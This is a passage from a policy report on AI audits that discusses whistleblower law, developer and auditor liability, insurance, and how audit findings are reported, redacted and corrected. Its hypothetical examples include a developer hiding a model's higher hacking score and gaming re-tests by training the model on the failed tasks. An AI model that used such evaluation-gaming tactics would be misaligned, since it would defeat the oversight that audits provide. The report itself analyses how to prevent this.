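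The law also protects these employees only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not punish an employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent one. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

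An employee who sues has to show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This rule is valuable because employers rarely state an unlawful motive.

Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected violations of law but not every danger. The Illinois act also protects whistleblowers, and California's AB 1405 protects auditors' staff from retaliation.

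### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

By October 2, 2026, OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

A week later, OpenAI accused the three researchers of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe what the researchers had done.

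The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed because of the way he had communicated with METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside the company, and urged it to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

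Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still send it something he was not allowed to share. Without knowing what the three sent, to whom and under which policy, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI punished a leak or used its confidentiality rules against people it found inconvenient.

| Protection | Would it reach this case? |
|---|---|
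| Research safe harbors | No. They cover outsiders who test a product, and do not limit what a company does as an employer |
| SB 53 | Possibly, if a researcher had reported a catastrophic danger or a violation to a manager or the government before the dismissal. Talking to METR would not be enough |
| California's general whistleblower law | Possibly, for an earlier report of a suspected legal violation to a manager or public body. METR is neither |
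| AB 1405 | No. It protects auditors' staff, and the three worked for the company under review |

Both possible answers assume that California law governed the researchers' employment. Their public letter would not help them under either law, because they wrote it after OpenAI dismissed them.

The same gap would affect a compulsory audit. Suppose an engineer in the earlier hacking example knows that her team reported only the lower of its two scores. SB 53 could protect her if she told her manager or the attorney general, but it does not list the auditor as a recipient of protected disclosures, even though the auditor's job is to find such omissions.

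A legislature could add appointed auditors to the list of protected recipients. This would bar a company from punishing employees for honestly answering a question within the audit's scope or for giving the auditor an unprompted warning. The company could still require staff to use a secure channel and punish anyone who sent out passwords or model weights. For voluntary reviews like METR's, the company and the evaluator could agree in writing at the start which employees may speak, what they may share and who decides in doubtful cases.

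## Developer liability and the weight of an audit in court

People injured by an AI system can sue its developer, even where no law requires an audit. The prospect of paying damages gives the developer a reason to look for faults before someone gets hurt. How honestly the developer looks depends partly on how courts use the audit report.

### How a claim reaches an AI developer

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Ana, who takes a blood thinner, asks what to do after missing a dose. The chatbot tells her to take three times the usual amount. She bleeds internally, and her medical bills and lost wages come to $400,000.

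Ana could sue for *negligence*, which requires her to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that state law makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and that the risk of liability encourages them to act reasonably. Under another California law, AB 316, the developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the chatbot acted autonomously.

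She could also bring a *product liability* claim, which concerns the product more than its maker's conduct. If she proves that the chatbot was defective and that the defect injured her, she may not have to prove carelessness. But many US courts judge a design by asking whether a safer one was feasible, so the two sides may still argue over much of what the developer should have done. Courts are still working out when software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed such a claim to proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot a mother blamed for her son's suicide.

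Either kind of claim can make an audit worth buying. If the chatbot injures 50 people a year as badly as Ana, and half of them win $400,000 each, the developer pays $10 million a year. If a thorough $1 million audit leads to repairs that halve the injuries, the developer would pay $5 million less a year in damages.

Damages are a weaker deterrent when victims cannot sue or the developer cannot pay. A rejected job applicant may never learn that an algorithm was involved. A developer with $10 billion in assets cannot pay for a $50 billion disaster, so the last $40 billion of harm has little effect on its decisions. An audit mandate is easiest to justify in these cases.

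### Three effects an audit can have

A legislature can decide in advance how much an audit should help a developer in court. Suppose the chatbot had a certificate from an approved auditor when Ana asked her question, but an internal email from two months earlier shows that a tester reported the dosing fault and a manager postponed the repair.

| Effect of the audit | What the developer must prove | What Ana must prove | Likely result |
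|---|---|---|---|
| Complete defense | The chatbot held a valid certificate at the time of her injury | The developer harmed her intentionally | She loses, because the email shows carelessness rather than intent |
| Presumption of reasonable care | The chatbot held a valid certificate at the time of her injury | Carelessness, using evidence that contradicts the presumption | The email overcomes the presumption, and she can win |
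| One piece of evidence | Nothing, though it can use the audit to argue that it took care | Carelessness, as in any negligence case | The jury weighs the audit against the email, and she can win |

In the last two cases, Ana must also prove that the carelessness caused her injury. She would probably find the email through *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Under a complete defense, a court might dismiss her case before discovery.

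The choice also affects which audit the developer buys. Suppose a lenient auditor charges $300,000 for a certificate and finds nothing. Under a complete defense, either the lenient or the thorough audit removes the $10 million in damages, so the developer saves $700,000 by choosing the lenient one. If the audit is only evidence, and juries give the lenient one no weight, the developer pays $10.3 million with the lenient auditor and $6 million with the thorough one.

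### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

California's SB 813, which now lets the state designate expert auditors, went through all three of these stages. In March 2025, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) offered a complete defense against claims for personal injury or property damage if a private body designated by the Attorney General had certified the AI system. The defense would not have covered claims of intentional misconduct. According to the bill's findings, reducing litigation risk "encourages investment and fosters innovation".

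The bill's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, wanted companies to accept stricter safety standards in return for legal protection. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman argued in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that this would create "a system of less risk than the industry standard". If certification prevented 45 of the 50 injuries a year, the bargain could benefit the public even though the five people still injured would lose their right to compensation. In Fathom's *Open Letter*, a group of scholars called the framework "novel and promising".

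The bargain depends on rigorous certification, and critics doubted that the bill would produce it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards. It also noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself and expected only a handful of organizations to qualify.

The shield would also have covered companies that used a certified system. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in its self-driving cars but sends them out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue either the company or the developer. The committee added that such companies would have a reason not to investigate, because what they learned might help prove intent.

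The Consumer Attorneys of California made probably the strongest objection, that a liability shield matters most when the safety standard is poor. Courts already let a company argue that it took reasonable care by following a good standard, so a company with a demanding certificate has less need of the shield. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* also warned lawmakers against deciding too early who should certify a company's good faith.

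After the Judiciary Committee raised its concerns, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that protected only developers. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a claimant could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption would have given developers little help in an ordinary negligence case, where a claimant has to prove carelessness anyway, or against a product liability claim that did not depend on carelessness. A presumption that claimants could overcome only with clear and convincing evidence would have been much more valuable to developers.

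The Appropriations Committee held the bill on May 23, 2025, according to Plural Policy (2025). That October, Freedman told Axios that a new version would change the type of legal protection. A Senate floor analysis from January 2026 no longer listed a presumption among the bill's provisions. TechNet, a technology trade association quoted in the analysis, complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives", which was fair because the bill had lost its main inducement for companies.

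The current clause first appears among the amendments in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), prepared for a July 1 hearing. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit "has been performed" under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

### What the enacted clause changes

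Ana's developer can rely on the clause to tell the jury about its audit. Ana can reply that the auditor never tested doses, and she can cite any bad findings herself. Courts could already consider such evidence, so the clause's main effect is probably to prevent arguments that an audit is irrelevant or decisive.

The clause covers the fact that an audit took place but does not mention whether the company passed. The July version required an audit "on the system or model", but the enacted text in GovBuddy omits those words. A developer might therefore try to rely on an audit of its general controls, or even of another product, though a jury could give such an audit little weight. The auditor also does not have to be one of the experts the state designates.

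SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, but the clause can have little effect until the state identifies standards. The deadline for doing so is a year later. Governor Newsom signed an executive order on September 18, 2026, to speed up the law's implementation, according to Fathom (2026).

The law also does not create liability solely because a company failed to comply with one of these standards.

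### A shield without an audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) describes a bill that would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. The bill would not have required an outside check. A developer could have qualified by publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report, by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements, or by signing a suitable agreement with a US federal agency.

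The Illinois bill defined critical harms as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Ana could still have sued over her own injury, but the victims of a much larger disaster might have had no claim. OpenAI supported the bill, saying it would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

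The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that people who carry out highly dangerous activities are typically liable even without fault, so a test of intent or recklessness set the bar "very low". Gabriel Weil, another law professor, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Fathom's original plan at least required an outsider to examine the system before its developer was protected. A developer that could get the same protection by publishing its own documents would have less reason to pay for an audit. Illinois later enacted the audit mandate in SB 315 instead.

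### When a candid report becomes evidence

Treating an audit as evidence creates a different problem, because the report can be used against the developer. Suppose the auditor had found that the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose in three of every 1,000 conversations about missed doses. If the developer had repaired the fault at once, Ana would probably not have been injured. If it had delayed, the report would help her prove that the developer knew about the danger, and might support *punitive damages*, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct.

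A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the developer to leave doses out of the audit. The developer could also have its law firm hire the auditor, and then claim *privilege*, the right to keep certain communications out of court. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for litigation. Neither rule covers the underlying facts, so Ana could still ask for the test logs.

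Involving a law firm does not guarantee that an audit report stays confidential. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over the security firm Mandiant's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had directed the work. The court concluded that Capital One would have commissioned a similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit. Claiming privilege would probably be even harder for a developer whose audit is required by law every year.

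Exempting audits from public records requests does not keep them out of lawsuits either. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill from Rep. Trahan's office, would require the largest developers to obtain outside assessments at least every six months, listing any "material weakness" in how the developers reduce catastrophic risk. The bill would exempt the government's copies from public records requests, but a court could still order a developer to produce its own. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would override state audit rules for frontier AI but preserve "generally applicable laws", which should include ordinary negligence law.

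Legislators could encourage candor in several ways:

- **An audit privilege** would keep the report out of court. Some US states have adopted one for environmental audits. It removes a reason for shallow work, but it most helps a company that found a danger and ignored it.
- **Lower government penalties** would reward companies that report and repair their own faults, as US rules on environmental self-audits do. Victims keep their evidence, but a company worried mainly about damages gains little.
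- **Conditional protection** would stop claimants from using a finding to prove negligence if the company reported it to a regulator and repaired the fault by a deadline. US courts already apply a similar rule to repairs made after an accident, so that companies are not afraid to make them.

Conditional protection seems the best of these. Suppose the deadline for repairing the dosing fault is ten days. If Ana is injured on day five and the developer finishes the repair on day eight, she cannot use the finding to prove carelessness, but she can still use the tester's email. If the fault remains on day 11, the protection ends and she can use everything. People injured before the deadline could lose the use of important evidence, so the rule should require a company to switch off a life-threatening feature immediately.

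This protection should accompany a minimum scope for the audit. Otherwise a developer could still avoid bad findings by not testing doses at all.

### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. A user in Spain who sued over a chatbot released after that date would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

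Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the developer does not comply, the court must presume the product was defective, although the developer can try to prove otherwise. A developer that withheld a relevant audit report could therefore be worse off than one that disclosed an awkward finding.

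The directive also helps claimants when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If Ana shows that a defect or the causal link is likely, the court must then presume it. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent her kind of injury. An audit that found such a violation would be very valuable to her. The EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, so claimants will have to wait longer to rely on them this way.

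A clean audit helps the developer less here than in a negligence case, because taking care is not a defense. It can still help to show that the chatbot was as safe as people were entitled to expect. The developer can also escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may exclude this defense. A clean audit does not establish that defense on its own, because one auditor may miss a defect that others could have found.

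The directive compensates individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some losses of property and data. It does not cover a job applicant whose only complaint is that a hiring tool discriminated against them. The AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022 could have helped with such claims when someone was at fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a link between the fault and the system's output.

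The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The applicant now has no EU-wide right to this evidence and must rely on national law and existing rules against discrimination.

### Whether insurers require audits

An insurer that pays Ana's damages loses money if a lenient auditor misses the dosing fault, so it has good reason to want an accurate audit. That makes it a better client for an auditor than the developer is. In principle, insurers could require audits even without a mandate and charge lower premiums to companies that do well in them.

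A few specialist insurance businesses have begun to do something similar. Armilla, which sells AI cover backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, assesses a customer's AI system before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. But other insurers have moved toward excluding these risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover.

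These examples do not show that insurers generally require AI audits, and there is little public evidence of how much a good result lowers the premium. Insurers have few past claims to estimate this from. For smaller policies, the saving may be less than the cost of the audit. If an audit cuts the yearly chance of a full payout on a $10 million policy from 2% to 1%, it saves the insurer an average of $100,000 a year. With the same reduction in risk, the policy would have to cover $30 million for one year's saving to equal the cost of a $300,000 audit.

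A legislature could strengthen this market by requiring developers to carry minimum liability insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to examine every covered developer, but only to avoid losses up to each policy's limit. A $100 million policy would give an insurer little reason to pay for work that prevents a $50 billion disaster. Insurance is therefore a better substitute for an audit mandate in cases like Ana's than in the catastrophes that frontier AI laws address.

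## Auditor liability for careless or false reports

When an auditor misses a fault, others besides insurers and developers lose money. Suppose Ana's developer had hired an auditor to test its chatbot's advice on missed doses. The auditor reported that 1,000 test conversations had produced no dangerous answers, but its staff had run only 100. The report was careless if the lead auditor signed it without checking the logs, and knowingly false if she knew about the missing tests. The developer, outsiders who depended on the audit, and the state could each take action against the auditor, but they would have to prove different things.

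### The company that paid for the audit

The developer has the simplest claim because it has a contract with the auditor. It must prove that the auditor broke the contract or worked less carefully than a competent auditor would have, and that this caused a loss. If the chatbot gave a dangerous answer in three of every 1,000 conversations, 100 tests had about a 26% chance of revealing the fault and 1,000 tests had about a 95% chance. The developer could therefore argue that a proper audit would probably have led it to repair the chatbot before Ana's injury, and try to recover the $400,000 it paid her.

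The contract may limit damages to the audit fee. The developer's own conduct can also defeat the claim. In *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010), New York's highest court confirmed that a company whose managers committed fraud generally cannot recover from the auditors who failed to detect it. A developer whose managers hid complaints about doses from the auditor could lose its claim for the same reason.

A company also has little reason to sue over a lenient report until someone gets hurt, but it may be quicker to sue over a harsh one. Brundage and colleagues describe an auditor who fears a lawsuit because honest findings caused a backlash against a product or lowered the company's share price. If only the audited company could sue, the threat of liability might make auditors more lenient.

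### Outsiders who relied on the report

The leading American case on auditors' liability to outsiders is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). The accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified the accounts of a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., and supplied 32 signed copies, knowing the importer would show them to lenders. The accounts showed a net worth of more than $1 million, but the importer was insolvent and had recorded over $700,000 in fictitious sales. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on the certificate to lend the importer money and lost much of it when the importer collapsed.

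New York's highest court rejected Ultramares' negligence claim. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the court allowed a new trial for fraud, because an auditor who certifies something without genuinely believing it can be liable even to strangers. A jury may treat very careless work as evidence that the auditor did not genuinely believe what it certified.

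American states now draw the line in different places:

- In New York, an outsider suing for negligence must show that the auditor knew the report's particular purpose, knew that this outsider would rely on it, and had some direct dealings that showed this.
- Many other states also protect members of a limited group that the auditor knew would receive the report.
- In California, since *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), people whom the auditor intended to influence can sue over careless false statements, but other outsiders generally need to prove fraud.

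A hospital that received the chatbot report directly from the auditor before buying the product might have a claim under any of these rules. An investor who found the report on the developer's website probably would not have one, unless the auditor had lied. The Illinois duty to publish audit reports may therefore give a careless report many readers who cannot sue over it.

*Ultramares* and *Bily* concerned lost money, and American courts have been more willing to compensate physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that had *Good Housekeeping*'s seal of approval, and a California appeal court let her sue the magazine's publisher. Ana might make a similar claim, particularly if she chose the chatbot because of its audit. She would have to prove that the auditor owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that a proper audit would have prevented her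 injury.

### The patients in the PIP case

The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system and implant design of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, TÜV carried out 13 checks at PIP between 1997 and January 2010 without finding a violation. In March 2010, French inspectors discovered that PIP had filled many implants with a cheap, unauthorized silicone gel. PIP went into liquidation that month, so patients sought compensation from TÜV, though most had never read its certificate.

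One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued in Germany for €40,000, and the German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what a certifier has to do. The EU court ruled in February 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if there were signs that a device might break the rules, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. Wery (2017), in *Dispositif médical non conforme*, notes that the ruling left room to extend liability from the manufacturer to the certifier. National law determines when a patient can claim damages.

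Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim that June because the lower courts had found no warning signs. In February 2020, in a health insurer's case, the court held that the certification rules are partly meant to protect patients, and that a certifier who culpably breaks them can owe damages. It sent the case back to a lower court to examine the facts. A claimant still has to prove that the certifier failed in its duties.

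French courts disagreed for years. A Toulon court found TÜV liable in 2013 and ordered provisional payments of €3,400 each to 1,700 women, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. France's highest court overturned that decision in 2018. In February 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) held TÜV liable and described its ruling as the first by an appeal court to do so. In May 2021, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) ruled on the case sent back in 2018 and also found TÜV partly liable. TÜV replied that this contradicted the EU ruling and a January decision from Versailles, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

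The highest court, the Cour de cassation (2023), settled the main question in May 2023. PIP made about 20,000 implants in 2004 but bought none of the approved gel that year. The court called this mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. TÜV had argued that comparing purchases with production required complicated accounting, which made sense only if an auditor already suspected something, and that the implants' rupture rate had been normal until late 2009. But its auditors had acknowledged checking the purchasing department.

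The court also found that the Aix judges had contradicted themselves. They had blamed TÜV for sales from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and they thought TÜV should have noticed it at an audit in November 2004. A patient may therefore have to show that a careful audit would have exposed the fraud before she received her implants.

TÜV's liability in principle is now final in France, but the court sent disputed parts of several cases to an appeal court in Lyon. TÜV's lawyer said in 2023 that thousands of individual medical assessments were still under way. EU law now requires surprise audits of medical device manufacturers at least once every five years, whether or not there are warning signs.

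None of these courts considered AI, but their approach would suit AI audits well. An auditor who had read complaints about wrong doses would have to investigate them, even if the original test plan did not cover doses. An auditor who had worked carefully and seen no warning signs would have a good defense.

### What the state can do

The state usually does not have to prove that a bad report harmed anyone. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, of skipping promised yearly reviews in more than 1,000 cases, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. The commission could bring a similar case against an AI auditor that advertised tests it had not run, but penalties specific to AI auditors would be clearer and could be much larger.

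The Illinois General Assembly's AI audit law requires the lead auditor to certify the results but sets no penalty for a false certificate. Its fines for defective reports and missed audits apply only to large frontier developers. The law gives victims no new right to sue, though it preserves existing rights and remedies. It does not cap auditors' liability or require them to carry insurance.

Another Illinois law generally shields licensed accountants from claims by people who are not their clients, except in cases of fraud or where the accountant knew that the client mainly wanted the work to benefit or influence the claimant. A nonprofit AI laboratory without an accounting license could therefore face broader claims than an accounting firm that made the same mistake.

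California's AB 1405, in the text published by CalMatters, requires a signed statement that the audit followed the law. It sets no fine, damages, cap or insurance requirement, but a false statement could lead to removal from the state's registry or a referral to the Attorney General. The Attorney General could probably use the state's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Penalties of that size would be a weak deterrent if an auditor earned several hundred thousand dollars from a single false report.

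### The immunity in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give licensed IVOs very broad protection from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct", which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from a law protecting makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, under which the wrongdoer must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose. Victims could not demand the auditor's documents before the auditor had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

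Under this rule, an IVO that carelessly missed a fault would owe nothing to the victims of the resulting disaster. Even an IVO that knowingly lied would owe nothing if a cyberattack caused $2 billion in property damage but injured nobody. The immunity also does not cover the lawsuit Brundage and colleagues describe, in which a developer sues over an honest but damaging report and no catastrophe has occurred.

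The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its fines apply only to developers, and a dishonest IVO might owe its victims nothing. An IVO's main risk is losing its license. The government would have to revoke the license if models the IVO had verified did not adequately limit catastrophic risk, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Even an honest, careful IVO could therefore lose its license over a fault it did not detect. The separate firms that check yearly whether developers follow their own frameworks would get no immunity.

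### How exposure changes the audit

Suppose an auditor charges $600,000. A quick audit costs the auditor $200,000 and leaves a 3% chance of a successful claim, while a careful audit costs $400,000 and leaves a 1% chance. The table shows the auditor's average profit after claims.

| Size of a successful claim | Quick audit | Careful audit | The auditor's most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $400,000 | $200,000 | Quick audit |
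| $5 million | $250,000 | $150,000 | Quick audit |
| $15 million | Loss of $50,000 | $50,000 | Careful audit |
| $1 billion | Loss of $29.6 million | Loss of $9.8 million | Refuse the work |

With these figures, careful work is more profitable than quick work only if a claim would cost more than $10 million. Above $20 million, even a careful auditor loses money on average at this fee. To break even against a possible $1 billion claim, it would have to charge $10.4 million. Brundage and colleagues also find auditors' liability out of proportion to their fees, and warn that auditors may refuse to examine the most dangerous systems, which most need an independent check.

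An auditor could instead accept the work and fill the report with disclaimers. It might say that it relied on the developer's figures, expresses no opinion on doses and accepts no responsibility to any reader. Some limits are honest and useful, but an auditor who excludes every difficult question tells the public very little. A mandate should therefore name tests that the auditor cannot exclude.

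The table assumes that the auditor can pay. A small firm with $3 million in assets and no insurance can lose at most $3 million, so even when a claim is larger, the quick audit still earns more ($310,000 against $170,000). Heavy liability could therefore drive out established firms and cautious nonprofits while doing little to deter a firm that is willing to go bankrupt.

Claims can also be very large even when each victim receives a modest amount. Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants* reports that a Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff in a case with 20,000 victims, for a total of €60 million.

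### Caps, insurance and the standard of care

A liability cap keeps an auditor's worst-case loss affordable, but it has to be high enough to give the auditor a reason to work carefully. In the example, a cap of $5 million would be too low, while $15 million, or 25 times the fee, would work. Germany caps the liability of listed companies' financial auditors at €16 million for ordinary negligence and sets no cap for gross negligence. It raised the limit after the Wirecard scandal. A cap for AI auditors should likewise not protect anyone who knowingly signs a false report. The main drawback of a cap is that victims of a large disaster would recover only part of their losses from the auditor.

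Compulsory insurance ensures that a small firm can pay up to the cap. The EU's AI Act already requires notified bodies to carry appropriate liability insurance unless their national government assumes the liability or carries out the assessment itself. Insurance can weaken an auditor's incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for the mistake. Insurers could reduce this problem by making auditors pay the first part of each claim and charging more to those with poor records. Nonprofits may struggle to afford premiums or find cover, so a state might have to set up a shared insurance pool before making insurance compulsory.

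Lawmakers could also change what claimants have to prove. A gross negligence standard would protect auditors from lawsuits over ordinary mistakes, but it would probably also protect many who rushed their audits. Ordinary negligence seems better for claims over physical injury, provided courts judge auditors by what they could reasonably have discovered at the time. For investors' losses, the narrower American rules are easier to defend, since the number of readers is hard to predict and investors can spread their risks.

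### A safe harbor that leaves someone responsible

A conditional safe harbor would protect auditors who can show they followed specified practices. Brundage and colleagues support a narrow one so that the threat of ruinous claims does not keep good auditors out of the market.

They urge caution because a safe harbor could create a liability gap, in which neither the developer nor the auditor is responsible for harm within the audit's scope. Suppose Ana's developer had a complete defense because its chatbot was certified, as the original version of California's SB 813 would have allowed. If the auditor were also protected because it had followed an approved checklist, Ana would bear the $400,000 loss herself.

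The FRONTIER Act avoids that gap in principle, since it does not give developers the same immunity. But a developer may not have enough money to compensate the victims of a catastrophe. PIP's patients had the same difficulty, and suing the certifier gave them another way to seek compensation.

To prevent such a gap, a legislature could limit auditors' protection to cases where the developer remains fully liable and has insurance or other funds to cover a specified amount. The conditions for protection should be specific, because a vague reference to "best practice" could protect an auditor who checked only paperwork. To qualify, an auditor might have to run every test it reports, keep the logs, disclose gaps in access and investigate warning signs. Ana's auditor would fail the first condition whether it was mistaken or lying about the 900 missing tests.

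## Reporting findings, correcting faults and setting penalties

A careful audit does little good if the company can soften the report or ignore it. In the hacking example, suppose an auditor discovers that the developer hid the model's higher score. The model solved 45 of the 50 tasks when given ten attempts at each, which exceeded the company's limit of 25. A manager reported only the single-attempt score of 10, and the company released the model.

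### From draft report to re-test

Someone can weaken or delay this finding at every stage before the company fixes the problem.

| Stage | Who can weaken or delay the finding | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The auditor, by choosing mild wording to keep the client | Written criteria for a serious finding, and a second reviewer |
| Factual check | The company, by disputing opinions as well as facts, or by replying late | A deadline, and a record of every change the company requested |
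| Final report | The company, by threatening to sue or to withhold the fee | Payment before delivery |
| Regulator's version | The company, by sending it late or with passages missing | The auditor sends the full text directly |
| Public version | The company, by removing embarrassing facts | A reason for every redaction, which the regulator checks |
| Correction plan | The company, by making vague promises, or the regulator, by approving them slowly | A named owner, a deadline and a measurable result |
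| Re-test | The company, by training the model on the tasks it failed | New tasks of similar difficulty |

The factual check is useful because auditors make mistakes. The developer might show that the ten-attempt test used an earlier version of the model, and the auditor would then need to test the released version. But the developer might also ask the auditor to call the missing result a "documentation gap", which would change the meaning without correcting a fact.

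Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct errors, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions, and would include their responses in the final record where appropriate. They suggest arbitration for remaining disputes, provided it does not significantly delay the audit. A law could let the auditor issue the report after ten working days with any unresolved objection attached.

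The EU already regulates several of these stages. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the auditor to write the report without interference from the company. The audit contract lists every duty under audit and sets a procedure for disputes. The auditor must attach it to the report and point out any changes to it, so readers can see whether the company narrowed the scope during the audit.

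If the opinion is less than fully positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe. The company then has one month to adopt an implementation report, according to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The company may reject a recommendation but must explain why and describe any alternative steps it has taken. This is weaker than a duty to fix the fault but stronger than the approach in Illinois, which does not require a reply.

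If the European Commission finds that a company has broken the special duties that apply to very large services, the company must submit an action plan that includes a second independent audit to check whether the other measures worked. Under the Council of the European Union's text of the act, a board of national regulators has one month to comment on the plan, and the Commission has another month to decide whether it is sufficient.

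These rules will apply to at least part of ChatGPT, which the Commission designated on August 31, 2026. The first audit period starts four months after the company receives notice, and the auditor then has a year to finish. OpenAI should therefore have its first report by about the end of 2027. It must send the report to regulators without undue delay but can wait up to three months to publish it, so the public may not see it until the end of March 2028.

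### How much to publish

The public could learn very different things about the hidden hacking score, depending on what the law requires the company to release.

| Public version | What readers would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail mark | The company failed | A late document and a dangerous model can get the same mark |
| Summary | The company left out a result above its own limit | The writer can play down the fault |
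| Redacted report | Both scores, the method and the company's response | The company may redact too much |
| Full report | All of this, plus the tasks and the attacks that worked | Criminals and competitors can use the details |

A mark helps a buyer who has to compare many products, but it can hide large differences. The EU uses three marks: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". A negative conclusion on any one of the act's duties makes the overall opinion on those duties negative, so a company that breaks one duty gets the same mark as one that breaks 30. The EU partly solves this by also requiring a separate conclusion on each duty.

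Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. They also suggest a public website, run by an oversight body, that shows each company's policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions.

A redacted report with a one-page summary seems the best default. The auditor should write the summary, because a company writing its own could pass a fairness test and still put the worst finding in the last line. The summary should follow a standard format so that readers can compare companies.

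### Checking redactions

Some redactions protect the public. If the report quotes a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards, criminals could use it until the company fixes the fault. A description of where the company stores its model weights could help someone steal them. Other redactions may protect a genuine trade secret, such as details of an unusual training method that a competitor could use.

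Publishing the two hacking scores, the limit of 25 and the date when the manager saw the higher score would embarrass the company but give an attacker little practical help. It is harder to decide whether to publish a failure rate for one particular kind of attack, since criminals could use it to choose where to concentrate. The company could publish a range at first and the exact figure after the repair.

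An Illinois developer might try to justify a redaction by saying the material was "removed for cybersecurity reasons", and officials who receive only the redacted copy cannot easily tell whether that is true. The DSA, by contrast, requires a company that removes information from the public version to give regulators the complete report and explain why it removed the information.

A regulator could check redactions in four steps:

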